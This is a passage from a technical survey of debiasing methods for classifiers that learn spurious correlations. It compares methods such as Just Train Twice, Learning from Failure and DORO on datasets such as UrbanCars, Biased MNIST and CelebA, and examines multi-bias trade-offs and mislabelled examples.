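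The alternative process doesn't have to be plausible. For Waterbirds, it would mean that the labels describe the scenery and that someone picked birds to match. We know this is false from Sagawa and colleagues' account of how they made the dataset, not from the images and labels. Error-based methods can still succeed on real data under the theorem, but their success depends partly on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. Lin and colleagues identify this assumption for environment inference, Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and the weak-model method of Sanh and colleagues, which all require the first model to rely heavily or entirely on the spurious feature.

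*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves a similar impossibility result for graph data, such as molecules. It avoids the impossibility by assuming that the same part of the graph is more strongly correlated with the label in every environment.

### Information that removes the impossibility

A record of the environments would distinguish the two digit processes, since colour's reliability varies between environments in one and shape's in the other. Lin and colleagues show that less direct information can also work. Suppose each example comes with an extra variable $Z$, such as the date or place of a photograph, and a function $\rho$ uses it to sort examples into environments. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest loss that any model can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $X$. Their method needs two conditions:

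- Given the intended features, $Z$ adds nothing about the label: $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$.
- For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, at least one split based on $Z$ makes its relation to the label change: $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0$.

They prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for their method to find the intended features, given some further assumptions. These assumptions are that the model is flexible enough, that every feature carries information about the label that the others lack, and that adding other features does not hide how unstable a spurious one is. The main proof also assumes that the features are already separate, as in a table. They extend the proof to linear mixtures of features, but not to the general nonlinear features that image networks learn.

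$Z$ can't be the label or a code that identifies each training example, because either would break the first condition. Environment inference assigns each example to an environment freely, so it falls under the second case.

The method's results on real data depended on the choice of $Z$. For predicting smiling in CelebA, with gender as the bias attribute, standard training scored 47.6% on the worst group and environment inference scored 50.5%. The new method scored 47.6% with one extra annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, none of them gender. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which is a questionable choice because smiling raises the cheeks, so the annotation may directly reveal the label. On satellite data, location worked better as $Z$ than climate, which helps to predict land cover.

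Even when environments are recorded, they may differ too little to identify the intended features. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed how far the spurious features shift between environments, a quantity they call $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is zero, the intended features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one version of their linear model, the amount of data needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed. Data from a few very different hospitals could therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones.

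### The assumption that the bias is easier to learn

The first model's errors point to the bias if the model learns the bias before the intended feature, as in Nam and colleagues' experiments. Defenders of error-based methods can argue that this holds generally because biases tend to be simpler than intended features, but that is an assumption we can't test from the errors alone. In the second digit process, colour is still easy to learn, but it is the intended feature.

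It is also uncertain why networks learn simple features first. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, suggests that networks may merely favour patterns that are unusually common in the data, and that nature or the way we collect data makes simple patterns common. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that it is unclear what makes a feature of natural images easy to learn.

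Recent theory gives some conditions under which the assumption holds. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analysed a simplified network with one intended and one spurious component. If a proportion $\alpha$ of the data is bias-aligned, and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and intended features, their condition is

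$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

When this condition holds, there is a period early in training when the expected loss is below $\log 2$ on every bias-aligned example and above it on every bias-conflicting one. With two classes, the loss is $\log 2$ when the model gives each label a probability of one half, so errors made in this period would separate the two kinds of example perfectly. To meet the condition, the spurious feature must be about 1.1 times as strong as the intended one when 95% of the data is bias-aligned, as in Waterbirds, and twice as strong when 75% is.

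However, Fazla and Hashemi treat the strengths as unknown, so a user can't check the condition. They also trained a real network on Waterbirds and found that its response to backgrounds developed much faster than its response to birds, but they measured this only for landbirds on land. In Just Train Twice, more than half of the actual error set was bias-aligned, far more than the theorem would suggest.

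LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze the training of a two-layer network without the usual simplifications. The correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input predicts the label alone. A third input matches the label in all but a proportion $\lambda$ of the examples. They prove that the network learns this shortcut first. As the number of inputs $d$ grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the bias-aligned examples and 0% on the others, even with enough data to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent.

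This is the behaviour that Just Train Twice needs, but the full proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so the bias-conflicting examples become vanishingly rare. When their share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule too, while keeping the shortcut. They also made the shortcut simpler than the task by design, so the proof can't show that real biases are simpler.

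The training algorithm and small changes to the data can affect which feature a model relies on. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained on synthetic data relied heavily on a simple spurious feature when trained with stochastic gradient descent, but less with Adam, another common algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to images of digits. A preference for simplicity helped when the pixel's intensity was low and the digit was the dominant feature, but hurt when the intensity was high and the pixel dominated.

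A bias can also be harder to learn than the task. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost,

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label because the rule is imperfect. Suppose one rule takes 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while another takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.2. The simple rule is cheaper up to 3,000 examples, and the complex one is cheaper after that.

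They tested this on coloured digits with an added watermark, drawn from a set of patterns that a network had to memorise before it could use them. The watermark predicted the label better than shape did, but its relation to the label varied between environments. Networks relied on shape with moderately sized training sets and switched to the watermark with larger ones. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across the colour and watermark experiments.

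Here the model learns the intended feature before the bias. Utama and colleagues trained their weak model on only 2,000 examples so that it would learn just the bias. On the watermarked digits, a weak model trained on a small sample could learn to rely on shape instead. Its errors would be the images whose shape and label disagree, and giving them more weight would make the main model rely less on shape.

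## UrbanCars and Biased MNIST: several biases behind one set of errors

A photograph usually contains more than one cue that can mislead a classifier. If a model uses several, its errors have several causes, and a method that treats all the errors as evidence of one bias may correct only that bias. To test this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a dataset with two biases in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*.

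### Two biases in one picture

Each image in their dataset, UrbanCars, has a car in the middle, a scene behind it and an object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. An urban car usually appears in an alley or on a crosswalk, next to something like a stop sign. A country car is usually on a forest or field road, next to a cow or a horse. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. *GRIT* (2025), which uses the dataset to test training on pairs of edited images, gives the number of images of each kind. For the two types of car together, they are:

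| Background | Object | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the car | Matches the car | 7,220 | 90.25% |
| Conflicts | Matches the car | 380 | 4.75% |
| Matches the car | Conflicts | 380 | 4.75% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 20 | 0.25% |

In the test set, all eight combinations of car, background and object are equally common, with 125 images each.

You can't tell from a low worst-group accuracy which cue misled the model, because both cues normally conflict with the car in the worst group. Li and colleagues average the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data, and measure how far accuracy drops below that average on three kinds of test image. The *background gap* is the drop when only the background conflicts with the car, the *object gap* is the drop when only the object does, and the *combined gap* is the drop when both do.

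### What the errors leave out

Suppose the identification model uses only the background. It misclassifies 400 training images, or 5%, and in 380 of them the object still matches the car.

Counting each error 19 times gives the errors the same total weight as the other 7,600 images, so the background no longer gives any information about the car. But the object matches the car in 7,220 of the other images and in the equivalent of 7,220 of the errors, which together are still 95% of the total weight of 15,200. The second model therefore gains nothing by using the background, but the object is as useful to it as before.

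The single-bias assumption holds for this identification model, since every example it misclassifies has a background that conflicts with its label. The final model can still be badly biased, because it may learn a cue that the identification model never used.

### Results on UrbanCars

Li and colleagues tested several error-based methods. They stopped the first model in Just Train Twice and in environment inference after either one epoch or two:

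| Method | Accuracy at training proportions | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, one epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, two epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Environment inference, one epoch | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
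| Environment inference, two epochs | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| DebiAN | 98.0% | 14.9 | 10.5 | 69.0 |

(The gaps are in percentage points.)

Just Train Twice narrowed the background gap and slightly widened the object gap when its first model was trained for one epoch. Training that model for one more epoch reversed this. Environment inference showed the same pattern more strongly, and Learning from Failure also narrowed the background gap and widened the object gap.

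Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the order in which a model learns the cues under standard training. They measured how often a model's predictions agreed with each cue on validation images where the cues were uncorrelated. After one epoch, the predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The errors after the first epoch should therefore have been mainly on images with a conflicting background.

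This explanation fits the one-epoch results better than the two-epoch ones. If the model followed the two cues about equally after two epochs, its errors should have conflicted with both about equally often, and upweighting them should have reduced both biases. Instead, the methods corrected the bias toward the object and worsened the bias toward the background. Counting the training errors that conflict with each cue would test the explanation more directly.

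The increase in the object gap for Just Train Twice at one epoch is also small, at 2.1 points. That is about five of the 250 test images in which only the object conflicts with the label, although the published figure is an average over six runs. The object gap more than doubled for environment inference, which is much stronger evidence of a trade-off.

DebiAN trains its identification model alongside the final one instead of fixing it in advance. It avoided the trade-off, but mainly because it had little effect. No gap changed by as much as one point.

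The combined gap shrank for every method in the table, though only by 0.2 points for DebiAN. When both cues conflicted with the car, accuracy was 28.4% with standard training and 55.8% with Just Train Twice at one epoch. Reporting only worst-group accuracy would have shown this improvement but not the trade-off.

Two obvious changes to the methods did not help. Training the first model in Just Train Twice for 40 to 60 epochs, the range that had worked well on Waterbirds, gave nearly the same results as standard training. Adding a second biased network to Learning from Failure, so that each might find a different bias, left all three gaps slightly larger than standard training did.

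### Perfect labels for one of the biases

The trade-off could mean that the errors identified the bias poorly. To check, Li and colleagues gave other methods the true labels for one bias, in both training and validation:

| Method | Biases with labels | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
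| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Cutting groups to equal size | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Cutting groups to equal size | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

(A negative gap means that accuracy was higher on those images than at the training proportions.)

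Training with labels for only one bias always left a larger gap for the other bias than standard training did. Ravichander and colleagues had often seen the same trade-off with artificial biases in text.

The errors seem to have tracked the background fairly well. Environment inference at one epoch gave a background gap of 4.2 points and an object gap of 24.7, while group DRO with true background labels gave gaps of 4.2 and 26.9. Identifying the background more accurately would therefore not have removed the trade-off.

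Labels for both biases helped group DRO considerably, but they don't make up for a lack of data. Cutting all eight groups to ten images each, the size of the smallest groups, left 80 images and lowered accuracy at the training proportions to 71.1%.

### Why the other gap widens

Li and colleagues describe the trade-off as greater reliance on the remaining bias. But the gap can widen even if reliance on that bias stays the same. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows this with a simple linear model in which the cues are independent of each other for a given label. Training gives a cue that matches the label with probability $r$ a weight of

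$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The model adds the weights of the cues that point to the right answer and subtracts the weights of those that point to the wrong one. It is correct if the total is positive.

For a background and an object that each match the car 95% of the time, the weight is 2.94. Suppose the model can also recognise the type of car from the car itself with 90% reliability, which gives a weight of 2.20. If the model recognises the car correctly, the totals are:

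| Test images | Using both biases | After removing the background bias |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Only the background conflicts | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Only the object conflicts | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Both cues conflict | −3.69 | −0.75 |

The object has the same weight in both columns. The model gets the third row wrong after debiasing because the background no longer cancels out the misleading object. The last row improves, but not enough to make the answer correct. This matches the overall pattern on UrbanCars, where one gap widened while the combined gap shrank.

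More generally, removing a bias lowers the total for every group that the cue helped, by the cue's weight. A group goes from right to wrong if its total was positive but no larger than that weight. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more biases never lowers the worst group's accuracy.

Alavi also tested the idea on photographs of birds in which the background matched the label 95% of the time and a watermark matched it 90% of the time. Randomly swapping the backgrounds during training reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the bird. Randomising the watermark reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background conflicted. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with standard training, 93.4% with swapped backgrounds, 85.8% with randomised watermarks, and 98.2% with both randomised.

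These results support the explanation, but they don't rule out that other networks come to rely more on the remaining bias. The theory also assumes that a method removes a bias completely. Alavi reports that when only half of the training examples were edited, 35% of the predicted drops in accuracy occurred. Alavi also discloses that AI assistants helped to develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so independent checks would be especially useful.

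### The watermark in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked at the photographs in ImageNet. Many of its training images of cartons carry a Chinese-character watermark with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the validation images of cartons has this watermark, so an ordinary test does not show whether a model relies on it.

ImageNet-W is a test set made by adding a transparent watermark to every ImageNet validation image. On it, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Larger models and those trained on more data generally lost less, but every model compared was affected. Versions of CLIP lost about four to five points, and some of the web images in CLIP's training data also show watermarked cartons.

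Li and colleagues then applied the error-based methods to the last layer of a ResNet-50. Besides the watermark, they tested reliance on texture and background. Texture drop is the loss of accuracy on images repainted in other artistic styles, and background drop is the loss when the background comes from another class:

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark drop | Carton increase | Texture drop | Background drop |
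|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.39% | 25.40 | 30 | 69.43 | 5.19 |
| Learning from Failure | 76.35% | 26.19 | 36 | 69.34 | 5.61 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.33% | 26.40 | 32 | 69.48 | 5.55 |
| Environment inference | 71.55% | 33.48 | 24 | 66.04 | 6.42 |
| DebiAN | 76.33% | 26.40 | 36 | 69.37 | 5.53 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.25% | 6.18 | 10 | 61.00 | 3.82 |

The paper counts any increase over standard training as a sign that a method amplified a bias. That is too strict for Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and DebiAN, which mostly changed the results by a point or less. The carton figures changed more, but the validation set has only 50 cartons, so one image changes the result by two points. A fairer conclusion is that these three methods had almost no effect on any of the biases. Environment inference had a substantial effect, making the watermark drop eight points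 larger.

Li and colleagues' own remedy, *Last Layer Ensemble*, edits the training images in a different way for each bias, for example by replacing the background or adding random watermarks. Each kind of edit gets its own last layer on top of a shared network, and another last layer trains on the unedited images. A further classifier estimates which kind of edit a new image most resembles and weights the layers' predictions accordingly. Separate layers are useful because the edits can interfere with one another. For instance, repainting the images to discourage reliance on texture can make a watermark stand out more.

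On UrbanCars, Last Layer Ensemble reduced the background, object and combined gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with an accuracy of 96.7% at the training proportions. It needs no bias labels for individual images, but someone has to know the number and kinds of biases and have a way to edit each one. Li and colleagues defend this requirement by noting that removing biases without assumptions is impossible in theory. Both digit datasets in the discussion of environment inference illustrate this. Still, the method could not have dealt with the carton watermark before somebody noticed it.

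### Seven biases in Biased MNIST

Learning from Failure did much better on Biased MNIST, which has more biases. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) introduced the dataset in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*. Each image is a three-by-three grid with a handwritten digit in one cell and distracting shapes in others. Seven attributes correlate with the digit: its colour and position, the colour of the background, the shape and colour of the distractors, and the pattern and colour of a texture. Each attribute has ten possible values, and each digit has a usual value for every attribute. An attribute takes that value 70% of the time in the training set and is uncorrelated with the digit in the test set.

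Learning from Failure reached 56.6% accuracy on the test set, compared with 42.0% for standard training and 27.2% for group DRO. Shrestha and colleagues also report accuracy separately for images with the usual and unusual values of each attribute. These are the differences between the two, in percentage points:

| Attribute | Standard training | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Digit colour | 35.9 | 28.4 |
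| Background colour | 31.2 | 15.8 |
| Texture pattern | 30.3 | 21.4 |
| Distractor shape | 30.0 | 22.2 |
| Distractor colour | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| Texture colour | 25.5 | 20.5 |
| Digit position | 6.7 | 7.5 |

Six of the seven differences shrank, and the seventh hardly changed. Accuracy on images with unusual values rose by about 15 points for every attribute, and it also rose on images with usual values. The model had evidently become better at recognising the digits rather than simply exchanging one bias for another.

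The weaker correlations in Biased MNIST probably explain much of the contrast with UrbanCars. About 8% of the training images in Biased MNIST have the usual value of all seven attributes ($0.7^7$), whereas 90% of UrbanCars images match on both cues. For any one attribute, 30% of the images are counterexamples, compared with 5% in UrbanCars. Biased MNIST also has far more images that conflict with several biases at once.

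The continuous weights in Learning from Failure may also help. If the biased network uses several attributes, an image that conflicts with five of them will tend to have a higher loss than an image that conflicts with one, and so receive more weight. If the network used only one attribute, the weights would leave the other six as predictive as before, as in the UrbanCars calculation. The improvement across six attributes suggests that the network used several, although the published accuracies do not test this directly.

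Whether an attribute becomes a bias also depends on the network. The standard network made little use of digit position. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that gave it information about position, the difference for that attribute rose from 2.2–8.7 points to 11.1–25.6 points across methods.

### Group DRO with more labels

The 27.2% for group DRO is an average over seven experiments, each with labels for one attribute. Accuracy fell to 16.6% when the method had labels for all seven. Seven attributes with ten values each have ten million combinations, so nearly every group in the training data is empty or has a single image. Minimising the loss of the worst group then means fitting individual images.

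That cannot be the whole explanation, because group DRO also did badly when it had labels for one attribute, which form only 100 groups. Tuning may explain some of the poor results, since Shrestha and colleagues chose the settings for this dataset from a single run with distractor shape as the labelled attribute.

They conclude that methods with bias labels did worse than standard training on Biased MNIST, but their detailed results include exceptions. Weighting each example by the rarity of its group reached 44.0% accuracy with labels for all seven attributes, slightly above standard training's 42.0%. With labels only for distractor shape, the same method again led to a trade-off. It reduced the difference for that attribute from 30.0 points to 4.4, but differences grew for all the others except position, and overall accuracy fell to 21.5%.

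### CelebA and the choice of tuning set

On CelebA, Shrestha and colleagues found that Learning from Failure did slightly worse than standard training. Its accuracy, averaged equally over the four groups, was 77.8%, compared with 80.3% for standard training and 88.5% for group DRO. It raised accuracy on blond men from 42.8% to 46.1% but lowered it on the other three groups.

Nam and colleagues had reported a 14-point improvement on the same task. Part of the difference is that standard training did ten points better here than in their experiment. The setting $q$ in the biased network's loss also mattered. The usual value of 0.7 gave 86% accuracy on blond men but poor results on the other groups, while $q = 0.1$ gave the best average. These CelebA results come from single runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

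Someone who cared only about blond men would have kept $q = 0.7$. The best settings therefore depend on which groups the validation score emphasises. Shrestha and colleagues examined this with a score that can shift its emphasis:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}},$$

where $p_g$ is a group's share of the data and $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on that group. At $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary average accuracy, and blond men count for less than 1% of the CelebA score. At $\alpha = 0$, all groups count equally, so blond men have a weight of 25%. At $\alpha = -1$, rare groups count most, and blond men make up about nine tenths of the score.

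They trained nine models for each method, using three learning rates and three strengths of regularisation, and selected the model with the best $\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha)$ at each of seven values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied widely with $\alpha$ for group DRO and the other methods that had improved accuracy on that group. Learning from Failure's accuracy varied considerably on both blond men and the remaining groups. The two methods whose accuracy varied least did no better than standard training.

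On Biased MNIST, the same combination of learning rate and regularisation gave every method its highest accuracy. The low learning rate and strong regularisation that help group DRO on other datasets did not help here.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that researchers should focus on methods that do not use bias labels in training, because these handled several biases better. But Learning from Failure reached its 56.6% with settings chosen for their accuracy on validation data that lacked the training correlations. Someone must know the biases to build such a validation set, as with the labelled validation groups in Just Train Twice. A validation set that removed only one of the seven correlations might favour different settings.

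### Whether the trade-off persists

Recent experiments show that the older methods still have trouble when a dataset contains several biases. Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and trained every method with the same optimiser and the same number of steps. Just Train Twice, with its first model stopped after one epoch, closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points. Worst-group accuracy in the same run nevertheless rose to 71.2%, from 20.0% with standard training.

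With more biases, the method can fail almost completely. Alavi added four artificial cues to photographs of cats and dogs, each matching the label 95% of the time. Just Train Twice reached 0.2% accuracy on the worst group, even with group labels for the validation set, and group DRO reached 34.4%. The training set has 8,000 images, and the expected number that conflict with all four cues is $8000 \times 0.05^4$, or 0.05, so an error-based method probably has no such images to upweight.

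*BiasEdit* (2026) reports results on a version of CelebA where the task is to recognise smiling and both gender and age are bias attributes:

| Method | Accuracy at training proportions | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.62% | 46.90% |
| Learning from Failure | 62.15% | 51.08% |
| Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble | 38.17% | 34.83% |

Learning from Failure gained four points of accuracy on the worst group but lost 34 on images like those in training. Adding BiasEnsemble, which had improved the method on datasets with one bias, brought both accuracies below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because a more strongly biased first network gave the conflicting images so much weight that the final model learned to predict the opposite of what the cues indicated.

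Language models show a related trade-off, though the debiasing methods differ. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four stereotype-reduction techniques on ten models and found that reducing bias on one dimension, such as gender, often increased it on another, such as religion.

Newer methods try not to treat the errors as a single group. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) argues that Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and environment inference typically assume at most one dominant bias. It proposes a method and a benchmark for multiple biases.

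*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks the images in each class by how many misleading cues they contain. The method trains a network, removes the images the network has learned, and continues training on the rest. In the paper's example, cows usually appear on grass in daylight and camels usually appear in the desert at night. The network should first learn to use the background. Once the images it can classify that way are gone, it should learn to use the lighting, and only then the animals. The order of removal gives the ranking, which a second stage uses to choose pairs of images for training.

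Kappiyath and colleagues report an average improvement of 10% on UrbanCars and on CelebA over earlier methods without bias labels. But the ranking relies on the assumption that images with fewer misleading cues are harder to learn. If a photograph is so blurred that even the desert is hard to make out, the network may learn it late even though the photograph contains both cues.

Some newer methods also do well on UrbanCars without group labels. In Alavi's comparison, *ShortcutProbe* (2025), which looks for biases in a trained model's features and retrains the last layer, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%. Just Train Twice had reached 71.2% with labelled validation groups. But ShortcutProbe did no better than standard training on the two versions of the Spawrious dog-breed dataset.

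Alavi's own method uses the errors to form hypotheses about the biases. It compares images that the classifier gets wrong, or is unsure about, with images that it classifies correctly and confidently. A vision-language model captions both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "the background matters". The method then edits the suspected feature in other images and measures how much the classifier's output changes. It keeps a hypothesis only if this change is larger than the change caused by an edit that should make no difference.

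On UrbanCars, this procedure identified both the background and the object as biases. Worst-group accuracy reached 94.1% when the procedure could choose from a library of exact edits designed for the dataset. With edits from an image generator, it averaged 72.0% over three runs, which ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%. On CelebA, the procedure identified gender as a bias but could not edit it reliably, and worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for standard training.

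## Mislabelled and hard examples among the errors

Even when a dataset has only one bias, some of a model's errors have other causes. Wrong labels are the most harmful, because upweighting them teaches the next model something false. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples in two classes, 100 of them conflict with the bias, and a random 2% of the labels are wrong. An identification model that uses only the bias attribute makes 296 errors. The last column counts each error 50 times, the setting Just Train Twice used on CelebA:

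| Kind of example | Number | Does the biased model err? | Weight after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned, right label | 9,702 | No | 9,702 |
| Bias-aligned, wrong label | 198 | Yes | 9,900 |
| Bias-conflicting, right label | 98 | Yes | 4,900 |
| Bias-conflicting, wrong label | 2 | No | 2 |

Two thirds of the errors are wrong labels. After upweighting, the wrong label outweighs the right one among bias-aligned examples, while the right label has nearly all the weight among bias-conflicting ones. The model that best fits these weights always predicts the opposite of what the bias attribute indicates, and would be right 1% of the time on data like the training set. This happens when each error is copied more than 49 times. With 20 copies, the right label still has more weight in both groups, although wrong labels have twice the influence of the counterexamples.

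If a share $c$ of the examples conflicts with the bias and a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the proportion of errors that are genuine counterexamples is

$$\frac{c(1-\eta)}{c(1-\eta) + (1-c)\eta}.$$

This is one half when $\eta = c$. The rarer the counterexamples, the less noise it takes to outnumber them.

The two-colour digits in the environment inference experiments have far more noise, with a quarter of the labels flipped, but they largely avoid this problem because the colours were matched to the labels after the flipping. A model that follows colour therefore predicts the wrong label for most mislabelled digits, which counts as correct, and wrong labels make up 25% of its errors, the same as their share of the dataset. If the colours had been matched to the true classes before the labels were flipped, wrong labels would make up 65% of the errors. Annotators' mistakes are usually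 closer to this second case, since the background is already in the photograph when they label it.

### Testing the methods with wrong labels

*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* tested Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice on biased data with random label noise. It also proposed its own method, which appears in the last row. Accuracy is on test data without the bias:

| Method | Coloured digits, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | Coloured digits, 5% conflicting, 50% noise | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | BAR, 10% noise | BFFHQ, 10% noise |
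|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.2% | 70.1% | 25.4% | 54.4% | 71.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 29.9% | 58.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 54.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.2% | 77.2% | 23.8% | 55.7% | 70.2% |
| Entropy-based method | 91.8% | 94.6% | 26.1% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

Learning from Failure did worse than standard training on every dataset. On the coloured digits with 10% noise, it was nine points behind, whereas Nam and colleagues had found it 24 points ahead on similar data without added noise.

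Just Train Twice's 24-point gain at 10% noise is harder to explain. The noise procedure replaces a label, with the stated probability, by a random draw from all ten digits, including the correct one. This leaves about 4,800 mislabelled bias-aligned digits and about 490 correctly labelled bias-conflicting ones, so a fully biased model would make roughly ten errors from wrong labels for each one from the bias.

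The number of classes may be part of the reason. With ten classes, random mistakes are spread over nine wrong digits, so each wrong digit has 1% of the labels, compared with 91% for the right one. Each error would have to be counted more than 91 times before a wrong label outweighed the right one. BFFHQ has two classes, so there is only one wrong label for each image. Under the same procedure, 5% of the labels would be wrong, and the limit would be 19 times.

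Removing the wrong labels first does not solve the problem. In one test, standard denoising methods removed nearly all of the roughly 5,000 wrong labels but also discarded many bias-conflicting examples, because mislabelled and bias-conflicting examples are both hard to learn. When the researchers used the true bias labels to give bias-conflicting examples 50 times the weight, the same methods kept those examples. This suggests debiasing first and denoising afterwards, provided the debiasing step does not emphasise the wrong labels.

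### Removing outliers from the error set

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, found annotation errors in the set that Just Train Twice upweights. In one FEVER example, the release year of the song "Nice & Slow" was 1968 in the claim but 1998 in the evidence. The annotated label was "supports", but the model correctly predicted "refutes", so Just Train Twice would have upweighted an example with the wrong label.

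Their remedy measures how far an example is from others with the same label. If $x$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, and $\mu_y$ and $\Sigma_y$ are the mean and covariance of these outputs for class $y$, the distance is

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1}(x-\mu_y)}.$$

The covariance adjusts for how much each feature normally varies within the class. They removed misclassified examples with unusually large distances from the error set and upweighted the rest. The bias attribute on both datasets was a negation word:

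| Method | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.8% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.8% | 50.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Just Train Twice without outliers | 87.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% | 77.3% |

Removing outliers produced small gains. On FEVER, removing 2,077 improved average accuracy by 0.6 points but did not improve worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, removing 1,821 improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points.

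Chen and colleagues then read samples of 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset. On FEVER, they found 24 annotation errors among the outliers and 1 among the others. On MultiNLI, they found 10 and 4. Outliers were therefore more likely to be mislabelled, but most were not. The method probably missed most of the wrong labels in MultiNLI. If 4% of the other training pairs are mislabelled, there are more than 15,000 wrong labels among them, compared with about 180 among the outliers it removed.

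The outliers came mainly from entailed pairs in MultiNLI and supported claims in FEVER. FEVER's worst group, supported claims with a negation word, belongs to the class that lost the most examples, which may be why that group did not benefit.

### Ignoring the highest losses

Methods such as CVaR DRO, which train on the examples with the highest losses, have the same weakness. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *DORO*, using the COMPAS reoffending dataset. They trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 people with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of 5,049. CVaR DRO and Hashimoto and colleagues' method were less accurate than standard training and very unstable on the original data, but became accurate and stable on the trimmed data. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels harmed both methods badly but hardly affected standard training.

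The flipped labels are the stronger evidence, because the 1,000 people were only those the model predicted worst, and many of their records may have been correct.

DORO discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses, then applies the robust method to the rest. With a batch of 1,000, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, DORO would discard the top 10 examples and CVaR DRO would train on the next 99. Adding this step raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% on CelebA, from 63.9% to 68.0% on CivilComments, and by about one point on COMPAS. Zhai and colleagues chose the models using labelled validation groups.

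A small group can be mistaken for outliers and discarded. The smallest group in the CelebA experiment makes up about 0.8% of the images, so discarding 1% could remove all of it. The improved accuracy suggests that this did not generally happen. But when Zhai and colleagues increased $\varepsilon$ with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy peaked at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and then fell. They suggest that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise. It could also be that the method discards too many images from the worst group beyond that point, and the accuracies do not distinguish the two explanations.

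The theoretical guarantee also depends on group size. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest average loss of any group on clean data, then

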